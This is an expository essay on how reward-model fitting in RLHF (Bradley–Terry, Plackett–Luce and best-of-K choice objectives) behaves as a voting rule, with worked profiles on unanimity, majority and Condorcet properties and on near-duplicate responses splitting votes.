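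The Bradley–Terry fit can violate PO when the differences have uniform directions but unequal lengths. Hollender and Kraiczy construct such a case, in which the lengths vary with direction so that the differences trace out an ellipse. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this step alone changes the Bradley–Terry weights to about (0.08, 1.31), which puts c′ above c. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

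PMC can fail even with ideal data, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable here. If the voters form two groups with different directions, PMC requires the reward to follow the larger group entirely. The reward would then switch to the other direction as soon as the majority changed, and a compromise between the two may be better.

This method does not transfer directly to rankings. Each Plackett–Luce stage depends on the rewards of all the remaining items, and a developer cannot rescale the differences within a slate independently, because the difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. The developer would instead have to control how slates are drawn. The result relating direction and loss would also need a new proof for the Plackett–Luce loss.

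Such a proof exists in at least one case, when the responses' features are independent draws from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. Let y be a response's feature in the voter's direction and g a feature at right angles to it. The voter ranks by y, and the fitted reward is py + qg, with q positive. At each stage, let s be a response's share of the remaining worth, and let M be the expected sum of s(1 − s) over all responses and stages. Integrating by parts against the normal density gives

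change in expected loss per unit of q = qM,

change in expected loss per unit of p = pM − J.

The term J comes from the points at which two responses swap places in the voter's ranking. It is positive because a response that moves up a place leaves the slate one stage earlier. Turning the weights away from the voter without changing their length therefore increases the loss, at the rate p(qM) − q(pM − J) = qJ. Closer alignment with a voter lowers the loss, as in the pairwise case, and the rest of Hollender and Kraiczy's argument still holds.

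With unlimited slates of this kind, each ranked by every voter, the Plackett–Luce fit therefore satisfies PO. This also holds for a normal distribution with unequal spread, as long as it varies in every direction, because stretching the feature space can make the spread equal without changing anyone's preferences. But the features of real text may be far from normal, and the result does not cover a fit to only a few slates, as in the four-response example, which has one slate.

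### Building unanimity into the rule

With linear rewards, a developer cannot avoid the problem by keeping only the majority's verdict on each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only these verdicts violates PO for some voters, although minimising a pairwise loss on the verdicts does satisfy PMC. With free rewards, the Copeland rule uses only majority verdicts and satisfies both axioms.

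The proof by Ge and colleagues uses nine responses with four features. One response, c*, has the value 0.2 for every feature. Each of the other eight has the value 1 or −1 for one feature and 0 for the rest. A majority prefers c* to each of the others, but no linear reward can put it first, because one of the eight always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, and the reward of c* is always lower. The rule must therefore put some response above c*. For any such response, they can find five voters who produce the same majorities but all prefer c* to that response.

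Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, also uses the list of unanimous preferences. It fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the response with the most majority wins among the remaining responses that some set of weights could put there without changing the earlier places or breaking a unanimous preference. In the four-response example, it returns a > b > c′ > c. The rule satisfies PO, PMC and majority consistency, and the winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking.

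The number of linear programs this rule solves can grow with the square of the number of responses. The rule also assumes that every voter's ranking follows some linear reward. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, the rule cannot fill even the first place. It also fails separability, so two groups of voters can produce the same ranking separately and a different one together. Ge and colleagues found this hard to avoid. A linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters, is separable but violates PO, and it loses separability when it is required to satisfy PO.

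Another drawback is that the rule produces an order, but tuning depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards. Ge and colleagues suggest finding weights that separate each response from the next by at least 1. In the four-response example, the smallest such weights are (2, 102), and the rewards are 104 for a, 2 for b, 1 for c′ and 0 for c. The gap between a and b is 102 times the gap between c′ and c, although the voters split two to one on the first pair and agreed on the second.

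Nasipuri and colleagues instead relax the reward model by adding a separate adjustment, called slack, to each response's linear reward. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that puts every unanimous pair, and every majority pair, in the right order by at least a chosen margin. If the majorities form cycles, the program drops enough majority pairs to break them but keeps all the unanimous ones. The program has a solution for any voter rankings and response features. In the four-response example, it needs no slack if the required margin is at most 0.0098 and each weight lies between −1 and 1.

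A new response has no slack, so the developer can score it only with the linear part. The linear part alone may still reverse some pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore wrote a second program that also penalises the linear part for each pair it fails to separate by the required margin.

They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions, and a text-embedding model supplied 768 features for each statement. The table gives the share of pairs that the linear part reversed:

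| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The second program cut reversals of unanimous preferences by about four fifths and took about a quarter as long as the Bradley–Terry fit. The reversals were counted among the pairs used in the fit, so they don't show how well the rewards order new statements. The comparison on majority pairs is also tilted towards the new programs, because they aim to follow majorities while Bradley–Terry aims to match the share of votes. The unanimous pairs are a fairer test because every method should get them right, but the programs required a margin of only 0.00001 on them. With β at 10, that margin would multiply the tuned model's odds by 1.0001, so a fit can satisfy the axiom with almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

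Another approach is to average the voters' weights. If every voter prefers a to b, the averaged weights also rank a above b, so PO holds. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the average direction by asking each voter for just one comparison. The developer must be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction, which may be difficult with text. The method also scales every voter's weights to length 1, which assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong. In the four-response example, the average is (0, 0.45). This ranks c′ above c, as all three voters do, but also ranks c′ above b, although two of the three voters prefer b.

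### Whether larger reward models avoid the problem

These results all concern linear rewards on fixed features. A large network that also trains its features might come close to free rewards, and so respect unanimity.

Hollender and Kraiczy tested this idea by replacing the linear reward with more flexible functions while keeping the voters linear. They prove that PO can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2 and suitably bounded parameters. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. The results hold for losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero, including Bradley–Terry's. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the networks behind language models. Their proofs use pairwise losses, so they do not establish the same failures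 for Plackett–Luce.

The proofs follow the same plan as the linear one. Hollender and Kraiczy place the responses so that the best rewards for the disputed pairs leave the function no freedom near two almost identical responses. They then move one of the two slightly in a direction that every voter likes and the fitted function does not. Pinning down a flexible function in this way takes many responses:

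| Reward function | Adjustable parameters | Responses in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 65 | 112 |
| Network of width 2 | 9 | 27 |
| Network of width 10 | 41 | 1,683 |

The polynomial counts leave out the constant term, which does not affect the ranking. Each case has more responses than parameters. These theorems therefore give little reason to expect a reward model with billions of parameters and far fewer training responses to fail on its training data.

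A simpler result supports the optimistic view. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided their features are in general position, meaning that none line up by coincidence. A slate of nine responses is well within this limit for a model with 768 features, so if the developer fitted separate weights for each prompt, the rewards would in effect be unconstrained.

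But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt. In the Habermas Machine test, the model had only 768 weights to produce 1,500 independent reward gaps, three for each of the 500 questions. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure also occurs, though at a low rate, with real rankings and ordinary text features.

A network large enough to fit every ranking may also fail to fit them all. Stopping training early or penalising large rewards limits how sharply the reward can change between similar responses, however many parameters the network has. In Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example, a limit on the weights was enough to reverse a unanimous preference.

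Better features can improve a reward model, but they also reveal more disagreement among voters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features fail to distinguish responses that voters judge differently. The agreement cost arises when no single reward can match the voters' choices between responses that the features distinguish.

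In an example from Dong and colleagues, the majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, with each majority two to one. The whole loss is embedding loss if all three responses have identical features, since the features then cannot show the cycle, and agreement cost if the features distinguish all three. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added detail to the features.

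They also report that the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If each new set of features contains all the information in the previous one, as their theory assumes, a reward built on the richer set can copy any reward built on the poorer one. The lowest achievable total therefore can't rise as detail increases, so any increase must come from imperfect fitting. Dong and colleagues show that fitting can go wrong when training alternates between updating the features and reward, and shifting the responses towards those with high rewards, because neither part of the loss is then guaranteed to fall.

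The trade-off is less of a concern for unanimous preferences, which can never form a cycle because any one voter's ranking satisfies all of them at once. Richer features therefore allow the reward to represent more unanimous preferences without making any of them conflict. Two responses with identical features always get the same reward, even if every voter prefers the same one.

On balance, the reply is convincing for a large model that fits its training rankings closely, but less convincing for one that developers have deliberately kept from fitting them closely. It does not help with new responses, whose scores depend entirely on features they share with other responses. There is also little evidence about fully trained reward models, since Hollender and Kraiczy's results are theoretical and Nasipuri and colleagues tested only linear rewards on fixed features.

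## Majority preferences under full rankings

With free rewards and complete rankings, the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce fits agree on unanimous preferences but can disagree when voters are split. The five-voter example in the first section showed that the Bradley–Terry fit can contradict a majority preference. The Plackett–Luce fit can too, sometimes in cases where the Bradley–Terry fit matches the majority.

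### What decides between two responses

With three responses, the six possible rankings form three pairs, each made of two rankings that are identical except that a and b are swapped, such as a > c > b and b > c > a. In both fits, whether a gets a higher reward than b depends on a weighted sum of three margins, one for each pair.

For Bradley–Terry, the weights come from the Borda count. In the ranking a > c > b, a has two more pairwise wins than b, so a voter with that ranking has weight 2. In a > b > c and c > a > b, a has one more win than b, so voters with those rankings have weight 1.

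For Plackett–Luce, set the worths of a and b to 1 and give c the worth x that makes the rankings most probable. Then raise a's reward slightly and lower b's by the same amount. If the likelihood rises, the full fit puts a above b, because the log-likelihood is concave and so cannot have a higher peak on the other side. The three kinds of ranking contribute to the slope as follows:

- In a > b > c, response a wins the three-way choice, which contributes 1. Then b beats c, which subtracts x/(1 + x) and leaves 1/(1 + x).
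- In a > c > b, the win for a contributes 1 and b's loss to c adds 1/(1 + x), for a total of (2 + x)/(1 + x).
- In c > a > b, the first choice favours neither a nor b, and a's win over b contributes 1.

| Margin | Bradley–Terry | Plackett–Luce | x near 0 | x = 1 | x very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c over b > a > c | 1 | 1/(1 + x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a > c > b over b > c > a | 2 | (2 + x)/(1 + x) | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
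| c > a > b over c > b > a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If c is very unpopular, the two fits use nearly the same weights. If c is very popular, Plackett–Luce gives almost no weight to rankings that put c last, but few voters submit such rankings. Nearly all the other rankings count equally, so the fit comes close to a simple majority vote between a and b.

To find x, let F be the number of voters who rank c first and L the number who rank it last, out of n. Then x solves

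n − L = n × x/(2 + x) + (n − F) × x/(1 + x).

### Four profiles

The next table applies both fits to four small profiles. The worths are scaled so that the highest is 1.

| Profile | Voters | Majority order | Bradley–Terry worths | Plackett–Luce worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 rank a > b > c, 2 rank b > c > a | a, b, c | b 1, a 0.74, c 0.21 | b 1, a 0.61, c 0.28 |
| 2 | 5 rank a > b > c, 4 rank c > b > a | a, b, c | a 1, b 0.86, c 0.74 | b 1, a 0.86, c 0.58 |
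| 3 | 3 rank c > a > b, 2 rank b > c > a | c, a, b | c 1, b 0.29, a 0.21 | c 1, a 0.26, b 0.20 |
| 4 | 6 rank a > b > c, 6 rank a > c > b, 5 rank b > c > a, 5 rank c > b > a | a first, b and c tied | a 1, b and c 0.83 | b and c 1, a 0.956 |

Profile 1 is the first section's example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a vote on colours in which three people rank blue (a) > red (b) > green (c) and two rank red > green > blue. Plackett–Luce puts red first, as Bradley–Terry does, but with a reward gap of 0.49 instead of 0.31. Multiplied by 1 + x, the weighted sum for a against b is 3 − 2(2 + x), which is negative for any x. In a larger electorate split between these two rankings, a comes first under Bradley–Terry if more than 66.7% of voters rank a > b > c, and under Plackett–Luce if more than 69.2% do.

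In profile 2, Bradley–Terry follows the majority on every pair, but Plackett–Luce puts b first, although no voter ranks it first. The weighted sum for a against b is 5 − 4(1 + x), so a would rank above b only if x were below 0.25, but x is about 0.61. In general, if a share p of voters rank a > b > c and the rest rank c > b > a, Plackett–Luce puts b first whenever p is between 40% and 60%. At exactly 60%, a and b tie and c has half their worth.

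In Profile 3, by contrast, Plackett–Luce produces the majority order and Bradley–Terry does not. Everyone prefers c to a, and three of the five voters prefer a to b. The other two rank c between b and a, which doubles their weight under Bradley–Terry, so it puts b above a. Under Plackett–Luce their weight is only 1.19, because c is popular, with x about 4.2.

The same profile is profile 1 with every ranking reversed and a and b renamed. Reversing all the rankings only changes the sign of each Bradley–Terry reward, so the Bradley–Terry fit gets both profiles wrong. Plackett–Luce lacks this symmetry because it builds every ranking from the top down, and it gets one profile right and the other wrong.

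### A majority favourite in last place

In profile 4, twelve of the 22 voters rank a first, so a is the Condorcet winner, but Plackett–Luce gives it the lowest reward because the other ten voters rank it last. At equal rewards, each first place adds 2/3 to a's gradient and each last place subtracts 5/6, so the total is 8 − 8.33 = −0.33.

The gap in reward is only 0.045, but tuning can magnify it. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and β is 10, the tuned model assigns 24% of the probability to response *a* after a Plackett–Luce fit and 76% after a Bradley–Terry fit.

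Longer rankings make the problem worse. Suppose a share p of voters rank a first, the rest rank it last, and the voters are evenly divided about everything else. Write H for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Plackett–Luce then puts a last unless p is at least (H − 1)/(H − 1/K):

| Responses ranked | Share of first places below which a comes last |
|---|---|
| 3 | 55.6% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 9 | 67.3% |

When voters rank nine responses, the largest number ranked together in InstructGPT, a response that two thirds of them rank first can get the lowest reward.

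On complete rankings, Bradley–Terry may not rank a Condorcet winner first, but it never ranks one last. As proved earlier, Bradley–Terry orders responses by Borda count. A Condorcet winner beats each of the other K − 1 responses in more than half of the n rankings, so its Borda count is above n(K − 1)/2. The average Borda count is n(K − 1)/2, since the K responses share nK(K − 1)/2 wins, so the Condorcet winner cannot have the lowest count.

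By the same argument, Bradley–Terry never gives first place to a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses a pairwise majority vote against every other response. Plackett–Luce can, for example when eight voters rank b > a > c, eight rank c > a > b, one ranks b > c > a and one ranks c > b > a. Response a loses to b and to c by 10 votes to 8, and nobody ranks it first. Yet its Plackett–Luce worth is 1.12 times that of each rival, because only two voters rank it last.

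### Plackett–Luce as a scoring rule

Penalising large rewards brings the fit closer to a *positional scoring rule*, a voting rule that gives each response a fixed number of points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Under a heavy penalty on squared rewards, all rewards stay near zero, and each is nearly proportional to the loss's gradient with respect to it at the point where all rewards are equal. A single small training step from equal rewards has the same effect.

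At that point, a response in place k has faced slates of K, K − 1, …, K − k + 1 responses. Its gradient is

1 − 1/K − 1/(K − 1) − … − 1/(K − k + 1).

This also covers last place if we count the certain "win" of the only remaining response. A response loses 1/(K − k) points by moving down from place k to place k + 1, so the drop to last place reduces its score the most. For three responses, the scores are in the ratio 3:2:0, compared with 2:1:0 for Borda. With nine responses, eighth place earns 37% as much as first, compared with 12.5% under Borda.

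Statisticians call these Savage scores. If all the alarm clocks described earlier ring at rate 1, the score for place k is 1 minus the average time at which the k-th clock to ring goes off. With nine clocks, the first few ring in quick succession but the last takes much longer, which produces the large gap at the bottom.

*Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) recounts Fishburn and Gehrlein's 1976 proof that every positional scoring rule except Borda elects a Condorcet loser in some profile. A heavily penalised Plackett–Luce fit must therefore do so too, and in the 18-voter example *a* wins at every strength of penalty. The 2026 paper also finds that the closer a scoring rule is to Borda, the less likely it is to choose the Condorcet loser. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, then second place of three is worth 1/2 under Borda, 2/3 under the heavily penalised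 Plackett–Luce fit, and 1 under a rule that counts only last places. The Plackett–Luce fit is thus a third of the way from Borda to the last-place rule.

A penalty can also change which response wins. Suppose the two opposing groups of profile 2 consist of five voters who rank a > b > c and three who rank c > b > a. Without a penalty, Plackett–Luce puts a first, because the first group's 62.5% share is above the 60% threshold. Under a heavy penalty, the threshold rises to two thirds and b wins. The Bradley–Terry fit keeps the Borda order at every penalty strength, because the swap argument still applies. So with Plackett–Luce, a developer who adjusts the penalty to prevent overfitting may also change the voting rule.

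These failures come from polarised profiles, so it helps to know how much the fits differ in ordinary ones. A standard benchmark is a very large electorate in which every voter picks a ranking at random. The majority margin between a and b and the difference between their scores are then both sums of many small contributions, so they approximately follow a joint normal distribution. They have the same sign with probability 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is their correlation:

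| Responses ranked | Bradley–Terry agrees with the majority on a pair | Plackett–Luce agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.2% (ρ = 0.943) | 87.7% (ρ = 0.926) |
| 9 | 83.0% (ρ = 0.861) | 79.8% (ρ = 0.805) |

By this measure, Bradley–Terry follows majorities slightly more often. Real voters do not rank at random, so the difference could be larger or smaller for them.

### Axioms and statistical estimators

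*A Non-Utilitarian Discrete Choice Model for Preference Aggregation* (2022) describes the Plackett–Luce fit as a voting rule that ranks alternatives by their fitted utilities. A known characterisation of Borda shows what this rule gives up. According to *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), Borda is the only rule that has four properties at once:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all responses alike.
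- Faithfulness: a lone voter gets their first choice.
- Cancellation: if voters split evenly on every pair, all responses tie.
- Consistency: if two groups separately choose the same winner, they also choose it together.

Plackett–Luce has the first two properties. It violates cancellation in the two-voter profile from the first section, a > b > c and c > b > a, where the voters split evenly on every pair but b gets the highest reward.

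Plackett–Luce also violates consistency. Suppose one group has 10 voters who rank a > b > c and 6 who rank c > b > a. A second group has 17 who rank b > a > c, 15 who rank c > a > b and 6 who rank c > b > a. Plackett–Luce puts a first in each group, but puts b first when all 54 vote together. The second group ranks c higher than the first group does, so pooling the rankings changes x and therefore the weights that decide between a and b. Borda counts add up across groups, so Bradley–Terry is consistent on complete rankings.

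The same paper reports a theorem by the economist Eric Maskin that Borda is the only rule that satisfies some natural axioms and a weak form of independence. This form lets the order of a and b depend only on how each voter ranks the two and how many responses that voter places between them. The first table illustrates this condition, since the Bradley–Terry weight is one more than the number of responses in between, while the Plackett–Luce weight also depends on how popular the third response is.

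Most other research on estimators as voting rules concerns different models. In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) propose designing rules by statistical methods and then judging them by the axioms of social choice. One example is the Mallows model, which assumes one true ranking. Each pair on which a voter disagrees with that ranking multiplies the probability of the vote by a constant φ below 1. The maximum likelihood ranking is then the Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters and always puts a Condorcet winner first. They also study a Bayesian estimator for the same model, which picks the response most likely to be truly the best but can violate majority consistency. Two reasonable estimators for the same model can therefore give different winners, so the model alone doesn't determine whether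 the result follows majority preferences.

Xia shows in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* that, with three responses, the estimator respects Condorcet winners if and only if φ + φ² ≤ 1, or φ up to about 0.62. The more noise the model assumes, the less the estimator follows narrow majorities. Xia also proves that no Bayesian estimator satisfies a strict version of the Condorcet criterion, which requires the winners to be exactly the responses that never lose a pairwise vote, whenever such responses exist. The theorem covers models with finitely many possible parameter values, so it does not apply to Plackett–Luce, whose worths vary continuously. Profile 4 shows, however, that Plackett–Luce fails the ordinary criterion.

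Like Plackett–Luce, *k-wise Kemeny* loses the Condorcet guarantee by considering choices from larger sets. It extends the Kemeny rule by also counting disagreements about which item is best in each set of up to k items. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) shows that this rule may not rank a Condorcet winner first. For k of 3 or more, it also differs from every positional scoring rule and from every rule that uses only pairwise majority margins. Unlike Plackett–Luce, it keeps a form of consistency for whole rankings.

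### Whether a convex loss can follow majorities

Both fits minimise a convex loss, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not also a global one. In learning to rank, researchers have asked whether minimising any convex loss leads to the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgements. When one ranking agrees with every majority, it is the ranking that contradicts the fewest.

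No convex loss always leads to scores that minimise these contradictions. In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) show that finding such scores is NP-hard, so a convex loss that always led to them would give a fast algorithm that most computer scientists believe does not exist. In *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking*, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved directly that no such loss exists, without relying on that belief.

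In one example, a minority rank a > b > c and a majority of more than two thirds say only that they prefer c to a. The rankings b > c > a and c > a > b then contradict the fewest judgements. A suitable loss must be almost minimal at some scores that produce each ranking. If the loss is convex, it must also be almost minimal everywhere on the line between those scores. Somewhere on that line b and c have equal scores, and breaking the tie in either direction must give one of the two best rankings. But those two rankings differ in more than the order of b and c, so no convex loss is suitable.

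The voters in that example leave some pairs unjudged, but a similar problem arises with complete rankings. One case is three voters who rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, with any convex loss that treats all responses alike. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the profile unchanged, so it turns any optimal set of rewards into another optimal set. Averaging the three sets this produces gives every response the same reward, and by convexity the average is also optimal. Slightly different rewards can then produce c > b > a with almost no increase in loss. That ranking contradicts five of the nine pairwise judgements, while a > b > c contradicts only four.

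Part of the difficulty is that one number per response carries too little information. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) proves that any convex loss that works for this purpose needs at least r(r − 1)/2 − 2 numbers for r items. For nine responses, that is at least 34 numbers, but a reward model supplies only nine.

These theorems don't explain the four profiles, which have no majority cycles. Duchi and colleagues also prove that broad families of convex pairwise losses can fail even in an easier setting they call low-noise. In this setting, if a beats b and b beats another response x, then a beats x by at least the sum of the two margins. However, their theorem allows voters to judge only some of the pairs, so some pairs can carry more weight than others.

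On complete rankings, Bradley–Terry with free rewards passes the low-noise test. Let m(a, b) be the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a, and suppose a beats b. Twice the difference between their Borda counts is

2m(a, b) + Σ [m(a, x) − m(b, x)],

where the sum runs over the other responses. If b beats x, the low-noise condition makes m(a, x) larger than m(b, x), so the term is positive. If x beats a, the condition makes x's margin over b larger than its margin over a, and the term is positive again. In the remaining cases, a at least ties x and x at least ties b, so the term cannot be negative. The whole expression is therefore positive, and a gets the higher reward.

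Plackett–Luce fails the same test. Profile 4 meets the low-noise condition because b and c tie, so there is no chain of two majorities for the condition to restrict. Yet the fitted model ranks the majority's favourite last.

### Changing the data to respect majorities

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that current practice respects majorities better than the theory suggests. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses, since a second annotator would double the cost. Under this assumption, they prove that the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies both PMC and the Condorcet criterion, so a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward. They offer this as an explanation for the practical success of RLHF.

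The theorem is correct, but each majority it refers to is one person's judgment of one pair. If a large population is divided in the same proportions as profile 4 and a different randomly chosen voter judges each pair, response a wins both its comparisons with probability (12/22)², or about 30%. The three labels form a cycle about a quarter of the time. The fit respects the majorities in the data, but those data usually don't show a to be the Condorcet winner.

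The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can vary freely. A real reward model shares its weights across many prompts, so it may be trained on thousands of similar comparisons in which a response similar to *a* wins about 55% of the time. It then fits a share of votes, and the Borda argument applies again. The assumption also doesn't help to choose between the two likelihoods when one annotator ranks a whole slate, as for InstructGPT, because both fits reproduce a single ranking exactly.

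Xiao and colleagues propose fitting Bradley–Terry to majority labels when each pair has several annotators. This fit gives the Copeland order described in the first section. They prove that with complete rankings and free rewards, the rule satisfies majority consistency, the Condorcet criterion, PO and PMC. It gives the majority order on all four profiles.

With Bradley–Terry, a developer can replace the voters' labels for each pair with the majority's label. This works even when the majorities form a cycle, because Bradley–Terry doesn't require the labels to be consistent with one another. Plackett–Luce has no equivalent that always works, because it uses rankings, and when there is a cycle, no ranking agrees with every majority.

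Majority labels discard the margin of each vote. In profile 2, each five-to-four vote becomes a single label, as a nine-to-nothing vote would. The three labels agree with one ranking, so only a penalty or early stopping limits the fitted gaps, and these gaps are as large as they would be if the votes were unanimous.

### A narrow majority or a compromise

Whether a fit should follow a narrow majority is a question of values. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that if most people prefer blue, a language model should return blue, and that green should make no difference. When the five voters compare only blue and red, blue wins by three votes to two under either fit. Adding green, which nobody ranks first, makes red the winner, although no one has changed their mind about blue and red.

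They recommend *maximal lotteries* instead of fitting a reward. This rule assigns probabilities to the responses so that no other distribution beats the chosen one by pairwise majority margins. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability, so response *a* would get it in profiles 1, 2 and 4. In a symmetric majority cycle, each of the three responses gets a third. They show that Nash learning from human feedback, a family of training methods that requires only pairwise data, approximates this rule.

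The case for a compromise depends on how much voters lose when they don't get their first choice. Suppose every voter in profile 2 values their first choice at 1, their second at u and their last at 0. Response a has a total value of 5, and b has a total of 9u. Response b is therefore better for the group whenever u is above 5/9, which is plausible if b is nearly as good as each voter's first choice.

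With two such opposing groups, the majority at which each fit switches from b to a is right for only one value of u. Bradley–Terry switches at 50%, which is right if second place is worth half as much as first (u = 0.5). Plackett–Luce switches at 60%, or at 66.7% under a heavy penalty, which is right if u is 0.6 or 0.667, respectively. The rankings alone don't determine u.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* studies how much total utility a voting rule can lose when voters rank by Plackett–Luce. Copeland, which follows majorities, and Borda, which favours compromises, both have much better guarantees than counting first choices. The paper describes the choice between Copeland and Borda as a long-standing debate. Copeland does better than Borda if the loss is measured by voters' distance from the winner in a space of opinions.

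The defence of compromise therefore supports Borda at least as well as it supports Plackett–Luce. Under Plackett–Luce, the value of a second place also depends on how strongly the developer penalises large rewards, which is hard to justify. And much of Plackett–Luce's preference for compromise comes from the bottom of the ranking, where annotators may be least careful. A developer who wants to protect minorities from responses they dislike could choose a scoring rule for that purpose and openly set the points for each rank.

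Developers can also avoid picking a single winner. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses with almost equal support. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, both standard RLHF and Nash learning give all the probability to the slightly more popular response, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome. They propose that a response's probability should be at least roughly in proportion to the share of voters who rank it first.

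The simplest rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*, which gives each response a probability equal to its share of first places. Kim and colleagues point out that no method can implement it from pairwise data alone, since pairwise shares don't determine first choices. They therefore base their method on an estimate of which first-choice shares are compatible with the pairwise data.

A developer with complete rankings doesn't need this estimate and can count first choices directly. In profile 4, random dictatorship would produce a 55% of the time and each of the others 23%. In profile 2, it would produce a 56% of the time and c 44%. It would never produce b, the only response that no voter ranks last.

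## Best-of-K choices and near-duplicate responses

Ranking nine answers is slow, so a developer may ask only for the favourite. People also supply such data without being asked. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, mention human agents who pick one of several replies that a language model suggests. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives a training objective for such choices. The likelihood of a choice includes only the first stage of the Plackett–Luce likelihood for a full ranking.

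If every voter sees the same slate, the fit amounts to counting votes. Let n(a) be the number of voters who choose a, out of n. Then

log-likelihood = Σ n(a) r(a) − n log Σ e^r,

and the derivative for a is zero when a's share of the total worth equals n(a)/n. The rewards therefore rank responses by their number of first choices, which is plurality voting.

A response that more than half the voters rank first always gets the highest reward. In the 22-voter profile where fitting full rankings put the majority's favourite last, fitting best-of-three choices would put it first, with 12/22 of the worth. But a Condorcet winner can come last. Suppose four voters rank a > b > c, four rank c > b > a and one ranks b > a > c. Response b beats each rival by five votes to four, yet it gets only a ninth of the worth, less than either rival. Both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce put b first when fitted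 to these voters' full rankings.

Plurality also does not reflect unanimous preferences below first place. If every voter prefers b to c but nobody ranks either first, both get zero worth, or equal rewards under a penalty.

### Similar responses split the vote

Xu and colleagues give an example with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population likes dogs and half likes cats, so people offered "dog" and "cat" split evenly. Adding "feline" should leave "dog" with half the votes and divide the other half between the two synonyms. The best-of-three fit then gives "dog" twice the worth of "cat", even though the two animals are equally popular.

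The problem with near-duplicates comes from Luce's choice axiom, under which adding a third option cannot change the odds between the first two. The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example involving two recordings of the same piece of music, which later writers replaced with red and blue buses.

Xu and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about reward learning. Responses come in two kinds, and a share p of voters prefer the first kind. Voters choose at random among responses of the kind they like. The starting model draws each slate of K responses independently, and a share q of its responses are of the first kind. The reward model gives one reward to each kind. Their Proposition 4 states that, for K of at least 3, the minority's kind gets the higher reward if

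p < F, where F = (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

F is the average share of first-kind responses in slates that contain both kinds, and p is the share of those slates that the first kind actually wins. With equal rewards, the fitted model predicts that the first kind wins a share F. If p is below F, lowering the first kind's reward makes the data more probable. If p is above F, raising it does, so the first kind, which the majority prefers, gets the higher reward.

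For pairs, F is always 1/2, so the majority wins. For slates of three it is (1 + q)/3, and for very long slates it approaches q. Xu and colleagues simulated a population with p = 0.6 and a starting model with q = 0.8. With pairs, the tuned model learned to produce the majority's kind of response almost always, but with larger slates it learned to produce the minority's kind. At K = 4, F is 0.66, which is greater than p. The failure occurs because the starting model usually produces what most people want, and those responses split the majority's choices.

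Proposition 5 gives the same condition for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. In both propositions, the probability of the majority's kind falls to zero as the amount of data grows. This result depends on using an objective in which adding data also weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the penalty's weight β were fixed, the wrong kind would gain probability without necessarily taking all of it.

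### An experiment with four responses

Xu and colleagues tested this on a real reward model using one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", which GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 at more length. The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4 in the second. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It picked a GPT-4 response in about 70% of queries in both sets.

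The reward model trained on pairs agreed with about 70% of the choices in a test set of pairs. The one trained on slates of four agreed with fewer than 50% and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher. Plurality predicts this result because the three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the votes, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 response gets 30%. The GPT-4 responses would have needed 75% of the votes in total for each to tie with the GPT-3.5 response.

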